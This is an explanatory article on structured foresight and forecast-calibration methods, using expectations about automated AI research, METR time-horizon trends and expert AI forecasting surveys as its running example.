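# Structured foresight methods for testing expectations about AI and other technologies

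## What an expectation about technology is and what it means to test one

Structured foresight methods are procedures for examining beliefs about the future before acting on them. Governments, companies and research bodies use them when they have to fund, regulate or prepare for a technology without knowing how fast it will develop. The best-known methods are horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), expert panels, scenarios, and stress tests of a plan against several imagined futures. Planners developed several of these for defence and the oil industry, and more recently people have applied them to artificial intelligence.

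The methods start from an expectation, which is a belief that a technology will reach some state by some time, and which people act on. The example from here on is "By the end of 2028, AI systems will carry out most AI research without human direction." A government that believes this might stop training AI researchers or rush a law through. It would first want to know whether the belief is sound, but nobody can test the belief as it is worded.

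### Making an expectation testable

The word "most" is ambiguous. It could mean most of the hours, experiments, computing power or discoveries, and AI could reach these milestones years apart. "Without human direction" is ambiguous too, because a scientist who sets a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday may or may not count as directing the work. It is also unclear whether one company reaching this point would be enough to meet the expectation.

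Real evidence does not settle whether the expectation is right. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR compared the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI system can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR also found that human researchers were still in control and that the models worked largely as assistants.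 In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Someone who holds the expectation can accurately cite the speed-up, and someone who doubts it can accurately cite McCandlish, so neither has to change their view.

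A testable version needs five parts.

| Part | Question | The running example, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What exactly will happen? | At one or more leading AI developers, AI systems choose, run and interpret the experiments that use over half of the research computing power, and no person approves or changes an individual experiment |
| Date | By when, and who checks? | 31 December 2028; an outside evaluator with access to the developer's records decides |
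| Conditions | What has to stay in place? | No law or agreement among developers forbids it, and developers still admit outside evaluators |
| Confidence | How likely is it? | 30% |
| Decision | What rests on it? | Early in 2027 a research funder chooses between five-year fellowships for AI safety researchers and tools for overseeing automated research |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a choice, and the 30% is only an illustration. Someone who counts staff hours instead is testing a different expectation. The conditions are there because an expectation can fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. If the companies did slow down by agreement, the example would be void, neither right nor wrong. A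 long list of conditions can excuse the failure of any expectation, though, so it is better to name only a few, in advance.

The number in the fourth row can be used later to check calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. The decision in the last row determines how much precision is useful. A funder whose fellowships run to 2032 may care little whether automated research arrives in 2028 or 2029, but a regulator drafting a reporting rule for 2028 cares a great deal.

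### Trends, forecasts, drivers and trajectories

People often present one kind of statement about the future as if it were another. A trend is a visible pattern of change up to now. The most quoted AI trend is the growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length doubled about every 207 days.

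Models soon learn to ace most benchmarks, and their scores on the next, harder test can't be compared with the old ones. To avoid this problem, METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale of human working time. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result, a measure of difficulty, does not show how long an agent can work unattended. In 2025, the blog Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that many readers had taken the trend in this measure as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would come within five years.

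Those readers had turned a trend into a forecast. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a date and ideally a probability, that someone can later score. Getting a forecast from METR's trend line requires assuming that the pace will hold, and the result depends heavily on that pace. Suppose the best agents had a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the most that METR thinks its present tasks can measure reliably. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it reaches about 410 hours, or ten working weeks, by the end of 2028. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year. At that rate the horizon reaches about 7,200 hours, more than three years of one person's work. The post itself forecast a likely return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing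 budgets.

A target is a statement of what someone intends to do, with no probability attached. For example, OpenAI has said it aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

A driver is a force that acts on the outcome in question, though official definitions differ a little. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the UK Government Office for Science, a trend becomes a driver once it acts on the policy area under study. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from the Centre for Strategic Futures (the foresight unit in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office), defines drivers as underlying causes. On the Singapore definition, Anthropic's rising benchmark scores are a trend and AI's help with research is a driver of that trend. On the British definition, the scores themselves become a driver for a university deciding how many computer scientists to train.

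A technology trajectory is the path a technology takes from research to use, including its speed and direction. The economist Giovanni Dosi popularized the term in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which argued that technical and economic forces interact to shape technical change. Dosi rejected two simpler accounts, one in which market demand selects from available technologies and another in which science produces technologies regardless of the economy. He also held that engineers work within a paradigm, a set of shared knowledge and problem-solving habits that makes some lines of progress possible and rules out others.

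Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, use the aeroplane as an example, with wing-load, take-off weight, speed and range as its basic measures. Progress in such technologies follows regular patterns even when relative prices change, and breaks in these patterns come with new paradigms. Language models that improve with more data and computing power follow a trajectory of this kind, and METR's trend is one measure of progress along it. The theory gives some reason to expect a trend to continue for a while, but it doesn't predict when the next break will come. This is a problem for the running example, since AI systems that do research might themselves bring in a new paradigm.

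Finally, foresight is organised work on several possible futures, done to improve decisions taken now. A forecaster would estimate the probability that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028. A foresight team would describe one 2028 in which it does and another in which progress has stalled, then ask what the funder should do today given that either could happen. According to the Government Office for Science, most forecasts rely on models that project past trends and assume that the way the system works stays fixed. These models become less reliable as the world changes, whereas futures work allows for change in the system itself.

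### Four tests

Once an expectation has its five parts, a group can first compare it with existing observations. Horizon scanning collects the observations, and driver mapping sorts them by importance and certainty. The time-horizon data partly support the expectation in the running example. METR uses self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those at which they succeed 50% of the time. Undirected research would consist largely of long, messy work, for which there is the least evidence.

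An expectation can also fail on a step that nobody wrote down. For AI to run most of the research by the end of 2028, agents must pick worthwhile questions, someone or something must check the results, there must be enough computing power for all the experiments, and developers must be willing to hand over control. Suppose a group gives each of these four steps an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. They are probably not independent (an agent with good judgement about questions would also help with the checking), so the real figure should be somewhat higher, but the expectation as a whole can still be much less likely than any single step. Foresight canvases, one-page charts with fixed fields for claims, evidence and assumptions, help groups identify such steps. So do roadmapping and backcasting, which lay out what has to happen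 between now and a given future.

Another test is to consult informed people who think the expectation is wrong. The Delphi method questions experts in anonymous rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. Structured interviews do something similar with one person at a time. Some disagreements are about wording. Two experts who give the running example probabilities of 10% and 60% may be picturing different amounts of human direction. Stating the expectation in the five-part form removes this kind of disagreement and leaves the ones worth studying.

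The remaining test compares the harm from ignoring the expectation if it is right with the harm from acting on it if it is wrong. A group can run this test without agreeing on how likely the expectation is to be right. If the funder pays for fellowships and automated research arrives on time, some fellows will finish with skills that few employers want. If it cancels them and automation comes late, the field will be short of people for years. Scenarios and stress tests make such comparisons systematic. The funder can also put off part of the choice by using triggers, which are observable values agreed in advance that set off a named decision. A precaution can be justified even when the evidence for an expectation is weak, if wrongly ignoring the expectation would do enough harm.

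### The layout of the Futures Toolkit

The Government Office for Science wrote its toolkit for officials with little or no experience of such work. The toolkit groups twelve tools into three stages: "What is changing?", "So what for our futures?" and "Now what do we do?". The right-hand column of the table shows which test each tool suits best.

| Stage | Tool | What it does | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
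| What is changing? | Delphi | Questions a panel of experts over several rounds | Disagreement |
| | Seven Questions | Interviews stakeholders in a set structure | Disagreement |
| | Horizon scanning | Collects trends and early signs of change | Evidence |
| | Three Horizons | Links fading assumptions of today to emerging patterns | Hidden steps |
| | Driver mapping | Sorts drivers by importance and certainty | Evidence |
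| So what? | SWOT analysis | Lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats | Consequences |
| | Scenarios | Describes several possible futures | Consequences |
| | Visioning | Agrees on a preferred future | None; it sets a goal |
| | Futures wheels | Maps the knock-on effects of one change | Consequences |
| Now what? | Policy stress-testing | Tries a policy in each scenario | Consequences |
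| | Roadmapping | Sets out the stages towards a goal | Hidden steps |
| | Backcasting | Works back from a preferred future to the present | Hidden steps |

Few projects need all twelve methods. The office suggests seven combinations, which it calls pathways. The quickest takes a day of workshops and covers futures wheels, SWOT and stress-testing, while the fullest can run for months. A Delphi exercise alone ideally takes three to six months, which is much of the time left before the end of 2028.

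Guidance differs on whether these methods suit a date that close. The Government Office for Science wants scenarios to look at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures holds that the near term is uncertain too, especially in fast-moving fields like technology, and that the right distance depends on the question. Singapore's position seems better for AI, because a developer's pace can double within a year, which leaves plenty of room for several futures within two years.

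### Where the methods came from

Much of structured foresight began in the early Cold War at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force and had to advise on kinds of war that had never happened. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method there in the 1950s. Their colleague Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might start and unfold.

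Companies took up scenarios in the following decades. The best-known example is Shell, where Pierre Wack's planning team had worked through a sharp rise in the price of oil before the shock of 1973. This greatly helped the method's reputation, but it is only one success, and scenario work that came to nothing is rarely discussed. Shell's planners also developed Seven Questions.

Governments then took up foresight. Japan ran its first national Delphi survey of science and technology in 1971, and Britain launched a Technology Foresight Programme in the 1990s. The UK's Government Office for Science still uses "Foresight" as the brand name for a long-running series of projects, according to its publication *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*. Singapore set up the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. Tools have also moved between business and government. Three Horizons first appeared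 in a 1999 management book, *The Alchemy of Growth*, and Bill Sharpe and Anthony Hodgson reworked it while working on a UK government Foresight project.

### Whether foresight can be wrong

Sceptics object that a method which predicts nothing cannot be wrong, and practitioners' own statements lend the objection support. The Government Office for Science describes scenarios as "neither good nor bad, wrong nor right". It also concedes that it will be hard to prove afterwards that a good outcome came from the futures work. On these terms, the work cannot be judged on its accuracy and can hardly be judged on its results.

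Practitioners reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. The Centre for Strategic Futures writes, "Prediction works when patterns hold, but foresight helps when they break." It draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where one can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Planners who treat uncertainty as risk look for numbers that do not exist. Foresight helps them make a wider range of preparations and see their own assumptions more clearly. The Centre admits that foresight gives no more certainty about the future than reading science fiction does, but it insists that there are wrong ways to do it, such as filling in a template without thought or using the exercise as branding.

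This reply is only partly convincing. A fire drill doesn't have to predict a fire, but it is only worth holding if people then behave better in a real one, which an investigator can check. The Centre's "wrong ways" are faults of procedure, and a group could avoid all of them and still decide no better than before. The reply also gives planners little help in deciding when to stop trusting METR's trend, because they usually learn that a pattern has broken only after the fact.

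A group can meet part of the objection by doing both forecasting and foresight. It assigns its 30% probability to the five-part version of the running example, which can be scored at the end of 2028, and uses the scenarios for the funder's decision. A single forecast provides very little evidence of how far to trust anyone's confidence, so judging that takes a long series of forecasts.

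## Overconfidence and how to measure it

A person is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. Of all the events to which they give a 70% chance, for example, 70% should happen, or 35 out of 50. A person is overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. If only 25 of those 50 events happen, they were right half the time, and their confidence was 20 percentage points too high.

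People can be overconfident whether they expect fast or slow progress. Someone who gives the running example a 2% chance is claiming to be 98% sure that it won't happen. If a tenth of the events to which that person gives 2% end up happening, the person is overconfident, even if each forecast sounded cautious. A measure of overconfidence therefore has to separate how sure people are from how optimistic they are.

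### Interval coverage

Many questions about technology have numerical answers, such as the best score on a test at the end of next year. A forecaster can answer with a 90% interval, a range they are 90% sure will contain the true value. Over twenty such questions, a calibrated forecaster's ranges should contain the true value about eighteen times. If they contain it eleven times, the forecaster was right 55% of the time while claiming 90%, a gap of 35 percentage points.

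If the questions are independent, luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score eleven or fewer in only about one in 17,000 sets of twenty. Sixteen hits would be much weaker evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would score sixteen or fewer about 13% of the time. But questions about AI are rarely independent. One better training method can push ten scores above their forecast ranges at once, so twenty AI questions provide less evidence about a forecaster than twenty unrelated ones.

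The misses also show whether a forecaster tends to guess too high or too low. If nine correct answers all lie above the forecaster's ranges, this suggests that the forecaster expects too little progress and is too sure of it. If the nine misses fall on both sides, they suggest only that the ranges are too narrow.

Sometimes you can tell that a group is overconfident before the answers are known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his personal website to give 90% intervals for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it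 turned out to be. The group was therefore at least 40 points short of its claimed 90% on that question. The same pattern appeared in all 30 questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad. The respondents were volunteers, and this method can't identify which of them are overconfident.

### The Brier score

Interval coverage doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. A forecaster asked for twenty 90% ranges could give eighteen from zero to infinity and two so narrow that they are almost certain to miss, and would appear perfectly calibrated while providing no useful information. For yes-or-no questions, the usual remedy is the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower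 scores are better.

The running example gives a 30% probability that AI systems will run most of the research by the end of 2028. If they do, the score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If they don't, it is (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for knowing nothing.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that the chance of an event is 30%. If they say 30%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If they say 10% to sound more decisive, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25, which is worse.

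The score rewards usefulness as well as calibration. Suppose five out of ten events happen. One forecaster says 50% for all ten and scores 0.25. Another says 80% for five of them, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens, and scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A third forecaster says 70% for all ten and scores 0.29, which is worse than saying 50% for all ten.

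A hit rate alone can't show whether forecasters were overconfident, because it doesn't measure how sure they were of each prediction. For example, the investor behind the yearly State of AI Report publishes a grade for each of its own predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 forecasts in the reports for 2018 to 2024. The hit rate is 53% if partial hits are not counted as hits, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts were overconfident.

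### The record on technology in general

Most audits of old technology forecasts can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because few of those forecasts carry a probability. Two such audits graded only whether and when things came about. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory had experts assess forecasts of military technology that several authors had made in the 1990s for the year 2020. The experts judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) compared a broader collection of technology forecasts with what had happened. Shorter-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it. Together, the two audits are evidence against the idea that technology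 forecasters always expect things too early, or that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

Long-range probability forecasts are scarce, mainly because they take so long to collect. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some looking 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. These findings concern political variables that change slowly, whereas AI benchmarks change quickly.

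The closest modern test for technology is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers have now scored 38 of its 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the misses on climate technology were all too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

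Neither group was clearly more accurate than the other on these short-range questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median still didn't beat trend extension.

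### Short-range forecasts of AI

On AI, the same participants erred in the opposite direction. For three tests of language models, domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the ranges where the scores ended up, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record in geopolitics, had given it 2.3%. This gives Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

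Forecasters were already making underestimates of this kind in 2021. In a contest that the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up that year, they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, and it reached 50%. They overestimated progress on making image classifiers hard to fool.

Overestimates of the pace of progress could be just as extreme. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviews an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. When a forecast there was too high, the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the true value would have fallen between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

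At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, opened a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
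|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
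| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group forecast benchmarks well overall and revenue badly. It expected software repair abilities and public concern to rise faster than they did. The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those three answers averages 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

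The 2026 round of the survey closed to entries on 25 January and nobody can score it until the year is over. Staff of AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, report their own places in the 2025 round in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. On the questions where they did worst, all three had expected faster progress than occurred. So people known for expecting very rapid change can be among the more accurate forecasters and still overestimate the speed of progress on some questions.

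The largest standing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It has no complete scorecard yet, but some of its forecasts have already failed. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the 2030 figure almost immediately. A reader commented that 33% meant only five problems out of fifteen. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the jump, but the forecasters knew the size of the test or could have looked it up.

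The panel's next forecast of near-term progress was little better. In the spring of 2026, when METR's time horizon at 80% success stood at 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

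In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders expected progress too soon, and by Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised within six months took between six and 18. In Todd's own panel forecasts, three outcomes fell within the stated range and two did not, both because Todd expected much slower progress. On FrontierMath, Todd had expected 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

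These comparisons clearly show that recent forecasters tended to underestimate the speed of progress. They are weaker evidence of overconfidence, because most of them compare a median with an outcome, and a median can be far too low while a wide interval around it still contains the answer. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because its participants gave low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

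### Forecasts of human-level AI

Experts' predictions about distant milestones are harder to check, but how they change over time is informative. In a 2012 review, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Several of the predicted dates had already passed.

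Later surveys have been larger and more careful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group AI Impacts has run four rounds of this survey since 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of reaching that point was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wait until that year shrank from 45 years to 18 between the first round and the last.

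A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since their forecast should already include anything they can foresee. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that the earlier dates were too late, because three coin tosses would all agree a quarter of the time, and the surveys polled different people each year. The individual answers give better grounds for doubt. Todd points out that in the December 2024 round, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those seven, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

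The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. In the same round, the researchers AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be automatable gave 2098, 56 years later than those it asked about all tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The headline year also depends on analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's points and how to combine the curves.

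Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to compile the invitation list. The survey is still useful, but a researcher whose answer moves by 15 years when the question changes slightly should not state a date to within five years.

### Why people are too sure

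Anchoring means starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting too little. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion for AI company revenue, which was partly out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning multiplied the figure they were given by two or three. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the median forecast of $16 billion and the outcome of $30.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, the larger mistake was about growth, since revenue rose about 4.8 times in a year. Respondents were anchored on an old growth rate as well as an old level. Todd describes a similar experience. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and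 Todd's forecasts often ended up halfway between the old trend and the new one.

A single vivid story can also keep forecasters from considering alternatives. The respondents who gave the highest forecasts for public concern about technology, above 5%, tended to describe one chain of events in which AI took jobs and voters panicked. On Cybench, many predicted that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would bring scrutiny. Both stories were plausible, but neither came true. One defence is to imagine that the forecast proved too low and ask why, then do the same for a forecast that proved too high. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, does this for robotaxis in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In one version, a lenient regulator lets a car company switch on a whole fleet at once.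 In the other, an accident brings a backlash and a year without growth.

People also leave out steps. A technology that works in the laboratory still needs money, permits, factories and buyers, and failing to count these seems to explain the optimism about hydrogen and carbon capture, although the tournament's results don't prove it. Mayland forecast that driverless cars would make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against an expert median of 7.3%, because each city has its own rules. The outcome isn't known yet. Forecasters can also make the opposite error of insisting on a step that the technology doesn't need. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was a long way from having original ideas. That belief was wrong and made the forecast much too slow.

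Incentives are the hardest cause of overconfidence to establish. Company leaders gain from sounding optimistic, but in Todd's comparison their forecasts of progress were only slightly too fast, and listeners can discount them too heavily. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI might be about a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP later gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. Mayland gave 40% and suspected that many of them had not considered Hassabis' remark. OpenAI's solution came in September 2026, within a few months of the date Hassabis had suggested. Pundits also have an incentive to make bold predictions, because people tend to forget forecasts that little will happen. The State of AI Report openly prefers bold predictions that are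 "wrong in an informative way", which is reasonable for a yearly report but lowers its hit rate.

### What calibration training can do

People can learn to be better calibrated, but experience alone is not enough. The usual courses combine expert teaching with personal feedback, often over several sessions, and a trainer may need 100 or more answers from someone to find a pattern to give feedback on. Telling people after each question whether they were right does not improve calibration, and neither does paying them by a rule like the Brier score. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that US intelligence agencies funded, a training module of under an hour improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11%, according to Chang and colleagues (2016), which is a worthwhile gain for the time but leaves most of the error in place.

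*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tests whether people can become better calibrated by seeing an AI's predictions. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first made 100 judgements, learning the right answer after each. They then practised with an AI, seeing its prediction after each answer, and finally made judgements without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

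Only the group with the over-cautious AI became better calibrated. That group's calibration error (zero is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. All three groups got about three or four percentage points better at telling the cells apart. The cautious display seems to have taught people little about which cells were difficult. It seems mainly to have made them less confident overall, which is still an improvement for people who are overconfident.

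It is doubtful how far this carries over to forecasts about technology. Each cell image had a right answer, the participants saw hundreds of them, and exactly half were cancerous. A policy adviser who asks an AI model about 2028 works under none of these conditions. Still, the experiment suggests that anyone who relies on an AI model's estimates should be cautious, because a display that accurately shows the AI's certainty can leave its user as overconfident as before. A very accurate system correctly reports high certainty, and the user may adopt that certainty without being as accurate.

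Pooling forecasts takes less effort than training forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, just taking the median of the forecasts people had already made produced a gain of about one standard deviation. Delphi panels build on this method. The median does not help, however, when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI benchmarks.

### When the event happens only once

All these measures need many resolved forecasts, but human-level AI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Suppose two experts give the running example probabilities of 10% and 60%. If it comes true, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.16, and if it doesn't, they are 0.01 and 0.36. One expert looks better either way, but a single result can't show who was well calibrated, because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens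 one time in ten.

A probability for a one-time event can mean something, although some people conclude otherwise. Each election happens only once, but we can still score a forecaster on a hundred of them, because calibration is a property of the forecaster across many events. It is harder to know whether skill on the events we can score carries over to an event we can't.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. A weak link is still possible, because 38 questions, or a dozen, give only a noisy measure of anyone's skill. But for now, comparing how well people predicted last year's benchmarks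 can't settle the argument over human-level AI.

People can agree on the benchmarks and still disagree about what follows from them. Suppose two forecasters both give 90% to AI agents completing month-long software tasks by the end of 2027. One thinks that such agents would have a 70% chance of running most AI research a year later, and the other thinks 10%. Assuming that neither sees any chance of this without such agents, their overall forecasts for AI running most AI research by then are 63% and 9%. If the agents arrive on time, the forecasts move to 70% and 10%, so the gap does not narrow. Epoch AI describes a real disagreement of this kind between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. They differ less over how fast benchmark scores will rise than over how well those scores reflect real-world ability.

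An intermediate question is useful when the two sides give it different odds. One candidate is the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose a believer in the running example gives a 90% chance that the share will pass 60% by the end of 2027, and a doubter gives 30%. If it does, the evidence favours the believer by three to one, so an observer who was evenly split should move to 75% belief in the running example. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the doubter by seven to one. However, the figure is the company's own count, and work under "high-level supervision" still has a human directing it, which the running example excludes.

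A question's resolution rules can also decide its answer. LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute requires at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland read the rules and gave a 2% probability for 2027. OpenAI published its solution too late for the institute to accept it by the end of 2027, so the question will resolve as "no" for that year and Mayland will get an almost perfect score. Mayland deserves the score, but it measures careful reading, and the 2030 question is a better guide to AI's ability in mathematics.

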